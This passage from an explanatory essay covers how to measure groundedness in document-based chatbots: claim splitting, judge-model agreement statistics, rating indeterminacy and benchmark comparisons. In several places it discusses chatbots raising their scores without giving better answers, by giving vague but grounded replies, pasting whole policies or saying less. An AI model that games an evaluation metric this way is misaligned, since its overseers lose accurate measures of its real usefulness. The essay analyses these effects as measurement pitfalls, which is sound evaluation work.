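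An employee asking about her leave needs the current figure, so the evaluator should fail an answer of 25 days even though last year's handbook supports it. A historian comparing the two handbooks needs both figures and their dates. For someone reading about a disputed medical treatment, a better rule would fail any answer that presents one side as settled. The evaluator needs the whole set of documents in all of these cases, because it cannot detect a contradiction from the cited passage alone.

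Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by removing documents that contradicted themselves. This made their labels cleaner, but a company's handbooks are unlikely to be so consistent.

### Opinions

If the chatbot had added "That's a generous allowance", most evaluators would not look for support in the handbook. Jacovi and colleagues' judges had a label for sentences that need no support, which covered opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers.

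The exemption works for small talk, but some opinions are the main point of an answer. Sarkar and colleagues imagine a user asking, "Is Acme doing well?" The model has to decide what counts as doing well, perhaps revenue growth or the report's own phrase "strong performance". A user deciding whether to buy shares would want the answer to name the evidence and the standard behind it, so an evaluator serving that user should check the evidence even if nobody can check the verdict.

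A source can also contain opinions. Ding and colleagues let a summary state a quotation's content as fact if the document clearly identifies the speaker, but not if the speaker is anonymous. This rule keeps summaries short, but a newspaper would want a stricter one, because "The company will recover next year" means something different once readers learn that the company's own chairman said it.

### Refusals

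"I couldn't find anything about leave in the handbook" makes no claim about leave that could be unsupported, but it does make a false claim about the handbook. An evaluator who exempts every refusal from checking would miss that false claim.

Jacovi and colleagues noticed that vague answers could exploit their metric in a similar way. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", and the reply would be fully grounded. They therefore had the three judge models also decide whether each response addressed the request, and counted it as inaccurate if all three agreed that it did not. This lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The second version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses two newer judges but keeps this check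 and the rule that one ungrounded claim fails a response.

The penalty is fair in that benchmark because the supplied document always contains enough to answer the request. Real document collections have gaps, and a company that penalised every refusal would encourage its chatbot to guess. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores refusals separately. A bare refusal gets no faithfulness score, and two other metrics record whether the model refused when the documents contained an answer and whether it answered when they did not. An employer could use the first to measure how often the chatbot sends staff to the personnel office unnecessarily, and the second to measure how often it makes up an answer when it should send them there.

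### Dividing an answer into claims

The evaluator chose to split the leave reply into five claims, and a different split would change the score. D could be two claims, that a deadline exists and that it falls on 31 March. Both are unsupported, so the score in the first row of the table would fall from 0.80 to 4/6, or 0.67. If the evaluator instead merged A and B into "You get 25 days, or five working weeks", that score would be 3/4, or 0.75.

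Larger units can also be only partly supported. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The attached quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. Depending on the definition, the sentence could fail, pass, or score two points out of three.

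Partial support was so common that the result depended on whether it counted. When a sentence from the model had an exact quotation, the quotation supported at least part of the sentence 99.7% of the time, but the whole sentence only 37.8% of the time. A language model made these judgments, and it agreed closely with two human annotators, both of whom co-wrote the study.

Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guidelines. When the researchers searched all the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The lower figure matters more to a clinician who will read only the quotation, while the higher figure matters more to a developer who wants to know how much the model invents.

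Checking small claims separately helps a developer find the exact detail that went wrong, but splitting a sentence too finely can separate a claim from its conditions. The handbook says that up to 5 days carry over if a manager approves, so it does not support the claim "Up to 5 days carry over" on its own. An evaluator deciding whether to publish a medical answer may prefer to judge whole sentences, because one wrong detail can harm a patient even when the other details are correct.

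### Kinds of support instead of one verdict

Sarkar and colleagues would replace the labels "supported" and "unsupported" with a set of *support relations*, which describe how a statement relates to its source. Their provisional examples are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on further assumptions. In the leave example, an interface could label "five working weeks" as a deduction that assumes a five-day week, so the employee would know at once whether it applied to her.

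Sarkar and colleagues want to help readers decide where to look closely, since people seldom have time to check every claim. They suspect that a plain "supported" label discourages readers from asking how the source supports a claim. They propose to collect candidate relations from linguistics and philosophy, and to keep those that trained annotators can tell apart and that make a difference to readers. Annotators would then label a set of statements and sources, which researchers could use to test language models on the same task.

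Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built the full set of relations or tested whether it changes how people read, and they acknowledge difficulties with the plan. Almost any inference depends on some unstated premise, so the category for further assumptions could end up covering most of the others. Even "You get 25 days" assumes that the handbook is still in force. Annotators might struggle to apply a detailed list of relations consistently, but readers might learn little from a short one.

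Deciding what counts as one statement is as hard for this scheme as for any other. The scheme would also need a way to represent support that is spread over several documents, some of which may conflict. Acceptable kinds of inference differ between law, medicine and science, so a set of relations that works in one field may not work in another. Judge models may add errors, because their verdicts can change with the wording of their instructions.

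Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the last concern is justified. When they asked language models to label sentences using their definitions, every model missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually by labeling them faithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the human annotators had consulted made its Out-Dependent labels more precise but did not help it find many more Out-Dependent sentences.

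Adding more labels would not remove the need for decisions either. If the employer wants a single score for its chatbot, someone still has to decide whether a deduction that assumes a five-day week counts as a success. The labels would at least make that decision visible, and teams with different purposes could calculate different scores from the same annotations.

### Testing whether a judge follows the rulings

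Once a team has made its rulings, it can write test cases to see whether a judge model applies them. Muller and colleagues did this for answers that have to rely on supplied documents and cite them. They began with seven ways in which such an answer can fail:

1. It includes irrelevant information.
2. It answers a question that the documents cannot answer.
3. It leaves out relevant information from the documents.
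4. It wrongly claims that the documents contain no answer.
5. It correctly claims that they contain no answer, then adds something unrelated.
6. It reports a fact correctly but with a missing or wrong citation.
7. It distorts the documents or makes an unsupported claim.

The benchmark has 144 tests, made from nine questions with 16 variations each. The variations change the answer or the documents slightly, and each comes with the scores a good judge should give. For a question about how Pluto and Neptune are related, one variation adds a sentence to the answer about the tilt of Pluto's axis. The documents support the sentence, but it is irrelevant to the question, so the judge should lower the answer's relevance score but not its faithfulness score. Another variation uses documents with absurd contents. An answer that repeats them accurately should get full marks, because the judge is supposed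 to check it against the documents and not against outside knowledge.

GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests and human annotators passed 96%. The best open model that Muller and colleagues had not trained, Llama-3 70b, passed 79%. The smaller version of Prometheus 2, a model built specifically for evaluation, passed only 53%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges.

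A finding about how to choose a judge remains more useful. Muller and colleagues trained a small Llama-3 model on GPT-4's evaluations, which raised its average pass rate from 40% to 81%. Its scores correlated with GPT-4's about as well as those of the smaller Prometheus 2 model did, yet it passed far more of the tests. A judge can therefore rank answers much as a stronger judge would and still get clear cases wrong. Although the trained model's average pass rate rose, its pass rate for faithfulness fell slightly, from 57% to 53%.

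Ready-made software had trouble with the tests too. Ragas, running on GPT-4, gave a faithfulness score of 0.75 to an answer about Pluto, although human annotators found every statement in it supported. Ragas had wrongly lowered the score because the answer included some irrelevant facts. DeepEval defines faithfulness similarly but produced quite different results, which Muller and colleagues attribute to the wording of the two libraries' prompts.

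A single annotator built the tests, with GPT-4 helping to draft the answers. The tests focus on extreme cases, and none of the 16 variations is designed to test common knowledge, background assumptions or dropped conditions. A judge could therefore pass all 144 tests and still treat claims A, B, C and E unpredictably, so the employer would have to write its own tests for those claims. One pair of tests could use the same reply, "You get 25 days", for an employee who has mentioned her three years' service and for one who started last month. A judge that follows a strict ruling on dropped conditions should pass the reply to the first employee and fail the reply to the second.

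## How an unsettled definition enters the scores

A team can score groundedness without deciding whether a reply that drops a condition from its source counts as grounded. A person or program still has to pass or fail each such reply, and those decisions affect the score even if nobody records them.

The clothing shop's policy accepts only unworn items, but its chatbot often writes "You can return the jacket within 30 days." In a hypothetical trial of 100 replies, the policy clearly supports 70 and clearly does not support 10, and the other 20 leave out the condition about wear. The pass rate is 90% if those 20 replies pass and 70% if they fail.

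### Where the question gets settled

The person who writes the annotation guidelines or the judge's prompt has the first chance to decide whether a reply that drops a condition counts as supported. An engineer who writes "Mark the reply as supported if the returns policy supports it" has left that question open, probably without noticing. Someone who reads the prompt later cannot tell whether the engineer considered dropped conditions.

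Small choices at this stage can change scores substantially. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, partly by having them judge the accuracy of answers in 600 question-answer pairs. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. The judges' accuracy rarely changed much. This is possible because a judge can pass fewer bad answers and fail more good ones while making the same number of mistakes. A manager who switches to a cheaper judge model may also change how strict the evaluation is.

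If the shop scores claims, an annotator or a language model then has to divide each reply into claims. "You can return the jacket within 30 days of delivery" could count as one claim, which fails under a strict ruling on conditions because it omits that the jacket must be unworn, so the reply scores 0. It could also count as two claims, that the customer can return the jacket and that the return period is 30 days from delivery. Only the first depends on the jacket being unworn, so one claim fails, the other passes, and the reply scores 0.5.

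The general effect is easy to calculate. Take a reply with *s* supported and *u* unsupported claims, and split each supported claim into *m* parts and each unsupported claim into *k* parts. If every part keeps the label of the original claim, then:

**score = ms ÷ (ms + ku)**

An answer with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 0.80. Splitting just the unsupported claims in half lowers the score to 8/12 (0.67), and splitting just the supported claims raises it to 16/18 (0.89). Splitting every claim in half leaves it at 0.80. Finer division therefore changes the score only if it splits supported and unsupported claims at different rates, or if parts of the same claim get different labels. The second case is likely to be common, since Zhang and colleagues found that quotations often supported only part of a medical claim. The judge experiments described below do not vary how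 answers are divided, so they do not measure the size of this effect.

An annotator has to label each of the 20 replies even if the guidelines do not cover it. If three annotators vote, the majority's reading becomes the label, and the minority's is lost unless the team saves the individual votes. A judge model may add an explanation, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) warns that judges' outputs often seem coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge applied the rule the team intended.

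Finally, an analyst averages the labels, and the 20 doubtful replies are no longer visible.

| Step | Who settles the question | What a later reader can find |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or judge prompt | the person who writes them | the wording, but not the questions nobody considered |
| Division into claims | an annotator, or a model with its own prompt | the list of claims, if the team saves it |
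| Labelling | annotators or a judge model | individual labels and explanations, if the team saves them |
| Averaging | the analyst | the formula and the average |

Averages can also combine several definitions. To train their models, Li and colleagues pooled three or four human-labelled datasets for each metric, including groundedness, and rescaled every score to a range of 0 to 1. A 3 on a five-point scale and a 2 on a three-point scale both become 0.5. Rescaling cannot reconcile the definitions if one dataset's annotators accepted outputs that dropped conditions and another's did not.

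Larger samples do not fix the problem, because the doubtful replies may be more common in one version of the chatbot than in another. Suppose the shop tests a new version that writes shorter replies:

| | Clearly supported | Condition dropped | Clearly unsupported | Pass rate if dropped conditions pass | Pass rate if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 70% |
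| New version | 55 | 40 | 5 | 95% | 55% |

The new version is better under one ruling and much worse under the other. Rodrigues found a similar problem with the trip-planning agents. The gap between what the judge counted and what the study meant to measure grew when agents could read each other's messages, so it biased the comparison instead of adding random error.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out and justify a meaning. Their use of "ambiguity" includes vagueness but excludes words that have several dictionary meanings when only one makes sense in context.

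People also settle on one meaning all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify three differences between people and models. First, models are cheap and always available, so one model's habits affect a huge number of decisions. Second, people may be more likely to treat a model's polished answer as final, and another person's as something to think over and argue with. Third, an institution such as a court interprets a term through a recognisable procedure, and others can find out who decided and appeal.

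The argument about scale applies directly to evaluation. One judge model may label every reply the shop's chatbot writes, while ten annotators would probably not all resolve the open question the same way, and their disagreements could alert the team to it. The other two arguments are weaker here. An annotator's label usually goes into a spreadsheet, where nobody argues with it either. Courts publish their reasons, but a crowdworker who labels 200 replies in an afternoon doesn't, so a judge model that explains each verdict may leave a better record. However, the crowdworker can ask the team what to do about worn jackets, which a judge that can output only "yes" or "no" can't do.

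Any usable measurement has to fix one reading, because the shop cannot calculate a pass rate while "supported" means two things. This is compatible with the position of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who accept that models must often pick one interpretation to be useful. They object only when this does some harm, for example by making a value judgement look like a neutral application of a rule. If the shop's team writes "Fail replies that leave out a condition", it fixes the reading as firmly as any judge model would, but customers' representatives or new colleagues can see the rule and argue for a different one.

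More detailed instructions help only up to a point. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric OpenAI wrote for a judge of political bias in ChatGPT. It lists specific faults to look for, but some of its terms, such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", are open to interpretation.

Agreement between judges also wouldn't prove that the question has one right answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which several judge models applied the principles that Anthropic uses to train its models, and disagreed about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. The experimenters proposed making the rules more precise until the judges agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that agreement might be more troubling, because it would hide the fact that reasonable people differ. This worry applies more to humanity's benefit than to a returns policy, where the shop would want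 its judges to agree on the reading it intended.

### Equal averages can hide disagreement

Two raters with the same average may still be interpreting groundedness differently. Suppose they label the same 20 replies and each passes 10, but they disagree about 6. Because their totals match, the first rater must have passed three of those six and the second rater the other three.

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
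|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| First rater fails | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 replies, or 70%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)**

Each rater passes half the replies. By chance, they would both pass a reply 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both fail it another 25% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the raters achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance.

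A team that compared only the pass rates would see 50% for both raters. It would also see 50% for both if they agreed on every reply (a kappa of 1) or on none (a kappa of −1).

Kappa can also mislead readers who don't know the pass rates. When nearly everything passes, raters have to agree very often to do better than chance. If each rater passed 17 of the 20 replies and they disagreed about 6, they would agree on 70% as before. But chance agreement would be 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so kappa would fall to −0.18.

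Caban (2026) explains in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa suits only designs in which the same two raters label every item. For ordered scores such as 0, 1 and 2, he recommends either weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two raters.

Many researchers call kappa values above 0.41 "moderate" and values above 0.61 "substantial". Caban points out that these labels come from behavioural research with human raters and have no special authority for AI evaluation. Of 55 papers he surveyed on the evaluation of AI agents, 26 did not report kappa or any other agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He selected the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field could be different.

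### Groundedness scores for a university chatbot

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study at MacEwan University in Canada, shows matching averages and modest agreement in real data. The researchers built JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams, and tested it on 43 questions. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning whether the knowledge base supported it, and for correctness. A judge model, GPT-5.4, used the same rubric. Its prompt included an example of a high, a middling and a low score, and it received the passages the chatbot had retrieved.

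The researchers left four questions out of the groundedness results because a filter had blocked them as attacks before the chatbot searched for any passages. For the other 39, the people's groundedness scores averaged 1.632 and the judge's averaged 1.667. The averages differed by only 0.035 on a two-point range, but the weighted kappa was 0.400.

The judge's score matched the middle of the three human scores for 28 of the 39 answers and differed by at least a point for the other 11. If the judge had scored all 11 higher than the people did, or all 11 lower, the averages would have been at least 0.2 apart. So it must have scored some higher and others lower, and the differences mostly cancelled out.

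The people agreed with each other much more closely. All three gave the same groundedness score to 89.7% of the answers, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.894, where 1 is perfect agreement. They evidently shared a way of applying the rubric that the judge did not fully reproduce. The study does not establish whether the judge interpreted "supported" differently or made mistakes.

The human raters agreed less when they scored another set of answers to the same questions, generated by a full-precision version of the chatbot's model on a different service. Their alpha for groundedness was 0.661, so the first result may partly reflect the particular answers they scored. The judge's kappa for groundedness hardly changed, at 0.389, but its kappa for correctness rose from 0.144 to 0.463, even though the rubric and judge were the same. An agreement statistic therefore describes a judge's performance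 on a particular set of outputs and may not apply after the chatbot changes.

Farinas and colleagues call 0.400 "moderate" and 0.389 "fair", though they also say the two values are effectively the same. This supports Caban's doubts about verbal labels. With only 39 answers, neither value is precise.

### Do judge models keep constructs apart?

A team may define groundedness and relevance separately, but the judge may still base both scores on one general impression. *Discriminant validity* is the degree to which measures of different constructs give different results when the constructs differ. The shop's reply "We deliver within five working days" is a good test when the question is about returns, because it is grounded but irrelevant. A judge that distinguishes the two constructs should give it a high score for groundedness and a low one for relevance.

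The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske discussed discriminant validity in 1959, along with *convergent validity*, which is whether different measures of the same construct agree. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers have paid more attention to whether judge models show convergent validity and repeat their own verdicts than to whether they measure the intended construct. In an experiment that Braggaar and colleagues cite, models' fluency scores tracked coherence better than fluency, which is an early example of poor discriminant validity.

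In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared a model's response with a baseline response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The judges had instructions not to mix the criteria, but scores on the five criteria were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs.

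High correlations do not prove that a judge has confused two constructs, since a better model may write responses that are both more correct and safer. But completeness and conciseness usually conflict, because adding detail makes a response longer, so it is suspicious if their scores rise and fall together. The simplest explanation would be that one score influenced the next, because the judges gave all their scores in a single answer.

 

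Feuer and colleagues therefore also had the criteria scored one at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the models' ranking stayed the same, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the problem does not come from asking for all the scores at once. The stable ranking is only indirect evidence for this, because the correlations between criteria could still have fallen.

They also checked whether each judge's overall verdict followed from its own five scores. They fitted an equation that predicts the verdict *o* from the scores *f₁* to *f₅*:

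**o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε**

The weights β show how much each criterion counts, and ε is what the criteria do not explain. A second equation allowed for combinations of criteria. Even with the better of the two equations, 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 44.6% in GPT-3.5-Turbo's remained unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 70.8% when the model reasoned before answering and about 90% when it did not. Much of what decided those verdicts was therefore either random or missing from the rubric.

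This doesn't show in the benchmark's published ranking, which converts the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. After the conversion, the five criteria explain at least 99.8% of the variation. The ranking looks much more orderly than the judgements behind it, as the two raters' pass rates did.

These judges are now old, and the rubric did not include groundedness. The JAMN Bot results are a small, more recent comparison. People scored the chatbot's answers 0.392 points higher for groundedness than for correctness, while the two averages from GPT-5.4, the judge model, were only 0.225 apart. The model may have distinguished the two less clearly, or it may just have been lenient about correctness.

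### When more than one rating is defensible

All the raters discussed so far had to choose one label for each item, even if they thought another was equally reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the choice of a judge model. *Rating indeterminacy* is the paper's term for cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, explains that both ambiguity and vagueness can cause it.

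Suppose two raters both think that "You can return the jacket within 30 days" could reasonably pass or fail. Forced to choose, one passes it and the other fails it, so their labels differ even though they hold the same view. Guerdan and colleagues would instead let each rater select every label the rater considers reasonable, and they call this selection a *response set*.

Nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices alone. If 70% of raters pass a reply and 30% fail it, the share who consider a pass reasonable is:

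**0.7 + 0.3β**

Here β is the proportion who would also have accepted a pass among the raters who failed the reply. If β is 0, the share is 70%, and if β is 0.5, it is 85%. The forced choices are identical in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" achieves this if raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

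The researchers tested the consequences by having nine commercial models rate items both ways, ten times each, on 11 tasks covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. For the fluency of summaries, for example, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

Guerdan and colleagues then selected the judge that agreed best with people by each of several measures. They tested how well the selected judges matched people's decisions about which outputs to block, and how accurately they estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected on response sets. In the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

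The 31% is a worst case, and in some tasks both methods picked the same judge. It also depends on a simulation, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for people's β, based on the values they had estimated for the models. Real raters might be more or less flexible than that.

The remedy requires fairly little extra data. Collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Considering every label takes raters more effort, and the method does not cover continuous scales, such as a score from 1 to 100. It would suit the shop's pass-or-fail labels well.

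### Telling ambiguity from rater error

The two raters who disagreed about 6 of 20 replies may have understood "supported" differently, or one of them may have been careless. The shop can find out by writing down a ruling on what "supported" means and comparing how often the raters agree before and after.

Suppose that four of the six disagreements concern the missing condition about wear. The team rules that a reply fails if it leaves out a condition, and the raters independently label the replies again. If the ruling resolves those four cases and changes nothing else, the raters now agree on 18 of the 20 replies. Each rater passes 8, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa rises from 0.4 to (0.9 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 = 0.79. The lack of a ruling had caused most of the disagreement. The pass rate also falls from 50% to 40%, although the chatbot's replies are the same.

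The two unrelated disagreements serve as a check. If they disappear too, the raters may have been more careful the second time, and the ruling may explain less of the improvement. If the four disagreements about wear remain, either the raters are not following the ruling or the ruling is unclear. Raters may also remember what they discussed, so new replies are a better test than the original 20.

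It also helps to ask the raters about each disagreement. A rater who overlooked a sentence in the policy will usually withdraw the label once they see it. If they have read the sentence and still think either label is reasonable, the definition has a gap.

A team using a judge model first needs to know how often its verdicts change when it judges the same output again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed when judges were rerun at a setting that allows random variation. For 28% of the questions, it took at least 15 runs each to get a dependable result.

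Once the shop knows this background rate, it can reword the judge's instructions without changing their intended meaning. If verdicts then change much more often than the background rate, the instructions probably leave a question open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of one policy to each case and, when the verdicts differ, sends the case to the people who write the policy. This method misses an open question if the judge resolves it the same way under every paraphrase, so it cannot replace the comparison between human raters.

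After adding a ruling to the judge's prompt, the team should check the cases that the ruling affects separately, because high overall agreement with human labels can be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that labelling rules that ignored the construct could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In the shop's trial, 20 of the 100 replies dropped the condition, so a judge that ignored the new ruling and passed all 20 could still agree with the human raters on 80% of the replies.

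## What a groundedness score can be used to decide

P15, the researcher whose company had settled on groundedness, asked her colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The developers did not want to answer, and the best plan anyone offered was to monitor for trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product if it scored badly, nobody replied. She thought the company might just ignore scores it didn't like.

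Van der Maden and colleagues describe a *results-actionability gap*, in which a team gathers evaluation data but cannot turn the findings into improvements. Seventeen of their 19 participants described this difficulty, more than any other.

### Why a score can lead to no action

P15's colleagues had not decided which scores were too low or what would happen if the product got one. Setting a threshold takes little technical work, but someone has to agree, before seeing the score, to delay the launch if it is too low. Another participant, P8, said that when bad results arrive late in development, the company releases the product anyway and nobody ever pays to fix the known problems.

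With a threshold, the team would know when to stop, but not what to repair. A chatbot might score 0.5 because its search finds the wrong passages, or because the model adds information that isn't in the right ones. P8 said the fault could lie in a combination of six components, and that finding it could take a separate set of tests. P18, a designer working on municipal services, made the same complaint about a score of 4.6 out of ten.

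The same score may also describe different problems. At the clothing shop, 0.5 could mean that half the claims in every reply are made up. If a reply that leaves out a condition is scored as ungrounded, 0.5 could instead mean that half the replies omit the requirement that the jacket be unworn. Made-up claims need urgent repair, while the omission might need only one more line in the chatbot's instructions or a more lenient scoring rule.

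Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams write down each component's most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. They also advise changing only one thing at a time. They drew this advice from earlier research and from teams that seemed to cope well, but did not test it. It should help a team locate faults, but the team would still have to choose a threshold and a definition.

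### Groundedness and relevance together

A second measure can help narrow down what went wrong with an answer. *DECO* (Zhu, Demarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft framework for building chat assistants that help software engineers search documentation and deal with faults in running services. Judge models score each answer's relevance, the relevance of the retrieved documents, and the answer's groundedness in those documents. The system combines the scores to sort answers into five categories.

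An updated version of the paper covers more than 3,000 messages from January and February 2025. In 23% of them, the answer had low relevance because the assistant lacked suitable documents. Only 0.1%, or about three messages, had a "grounding issue", meaning the assistant found relevant documents but gave an answer they did not support. A team with these results would work on its documents and search before trying to stop the model from making things up.

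Users' ratings support that priority. Of the lowest-rated answers, 44% had documentation issues, and in 93% of those the assistant said it had found nothing relevant. A groundedness check would probably pass these honest replies, but they did not help the engineers.

Another category, "Relevant-General", contains highly relevant answers that draw on the model's training and not necessarily on the documents. Such an answer may be all an engineer needs for a general programming question. It is riskier for a question about Microsoft's own procedure for restarting a service, because the model may be guessing. Both answers could get the same low groundedness score.

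Zhu and colleagues describe the 0.1% as the share of hallucinations, but an unsupported answer could count as Relevant-General if the judge found it relevant, so the share of answers without support in the documents may be much higher. A high relevance score also doesn't establish that an answer is true. In a separate test on 54 questions, a language model's ratings correlated at only 0.35 with users' ratings, and experts found subtle errors in answers that looked plausible to others.

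### Comparing two versions of one system

A fixed definition of groundedness can work for comparing an old version of a chatbot with a new one, even if the definition is arbitrary. If the shop uses the same questions, judge and instructions for both versions, a strict ruling on dropped conditions will count against both equally. The comparison can mislead if the new version changes the disputed cases, as when shorter replies raised the shop's pass rate under one ruling and lowered it under the other. The team can check for this by scoring those cases under both rulings.

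Groundedness scores from different judges can't be compared. The second version of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that asks models to write long answers from a supplied document, kept the prompts but replaced the judges. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was an early leader on the first version with 83.6%. When *The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced the second version in December 2025, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro led with only 74.2%.

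The new judges are stricter, which could account for the whole difference. The developers tested possible judges on 320 responses that people had also rated. The accuracy, precision and recall they published imply the following pass rates:

| Who judged | Instructions | Responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | old | 96% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | old | 85% |
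| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | old | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | new | 77% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | new | 64% |

The old judges passed an average of 86% of the responses, and the new ones passed 70% of the same responses. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed to this difference. With the old instructions, GPT-5 passed 88% of the responses, catching 19 of the 68 ungrounded ones and wrongly failing 18 of the 252 grounded ones. With the new instructions, which differ only slightly, it caught 46 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 69 grounded ones. A team that changes its judge should therefore score the old version of its product again with the new judge.

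### Better scores and worse answers

A team that keeps choosing the version with the higher groundedness score may end up with worse answers. The shop's chatbot could answer every question by pasting in the whole returns policy. Every claim would have support, but customers would have to find the answer themselves. Copying also avoids the risk of a wrong inference, so a chatbot tuned for groundedness might quote the 30-day rule instead of working out that a customer has two days left.

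Saying less raises the score too, if one unsupported claim fails a reply. Suppose that each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A reply with *n* claims then passes with this probability:

**P(pass) = 0.98ⁿ**

That is 67% for a reply with twenty claims and 90% for one with five. The shop could gain 23 percentage points by cutting each reply from twenty claims to five, without making any claim more reliable.

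FACTS Grounding separately checks whether a response meets the request, which gives some protection against this. Jacovi and colleagues designed the original check to remove only the worst responses, so an answer that left out a few useful details would probably pass. A response that copied the right pages could also pass, because it would contain the answer.

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) came next after Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. These scores combine the two checks, so a reader can't tell from o3's low score whether it invented more than the others or evaded more questions.

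Another benchmark in the same suite consists of questions about images and has separate scores for the two kinds of failure. Annotators list the essential facts for each question. A judge then checks whether the response covers enough of them and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on contradictions (57.3%) but better on coverage (68.4%). The shop could do the same for its most common questions, and would then notice if its groundedness score rose because the replies had stopped mentioning store credit.

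### Passing or blocking a release

A threshold makes sense only for a particular judge. If a company required 70% of responses to pass, it would have approved the 320 responses in the table with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and blocked them with GPT-5. Before choosing a threshold, a team therefore needs to compare its judge's ratings with human ratings on a sample of its own outputs.

The definition also has to reflect how much harm different failures cause. One of van der Maden's participants, P4, thought an evaluation strategy should be proportional to the stakes. Another, who worked on software that transcribes clinical conversations, said that one wrong word can negate an entire report. An average hides such errors because a single dangerous claim has little effect on it.

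The shop could require that at least 95% of claims have support and that no reply in the trial promises a refund the policy does not allow. A trial can meet the second requirement even if the system sometimes makes such promises. If a share *p* of all replies contain one, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A trial of 300 replies with no false promises is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

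The shop should also decide in advance who will postpone the launch if the chatbot fails. A score of 0.5 would then delay the launch even if nobody yet knew why the score was low.

### Comparing products from different suppliers

A buyer comparing suppliers needs a single definition for all of them, and products that do the same job. Both requirements caused trouble in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested three AI tools for legal research on 202 questions registered publicly beforehand. The tools were Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from its rival Thomson Reuters.

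Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as grounded if its key statements validly cited relevant legal documents, and as misgrounded if a cited source did not support the statement or did not apply. They note that this is stricter than the usual definition of groundedness. An answer can describe a retrieved case faithfully and still be misgrounded because a higher court has overruled the case.

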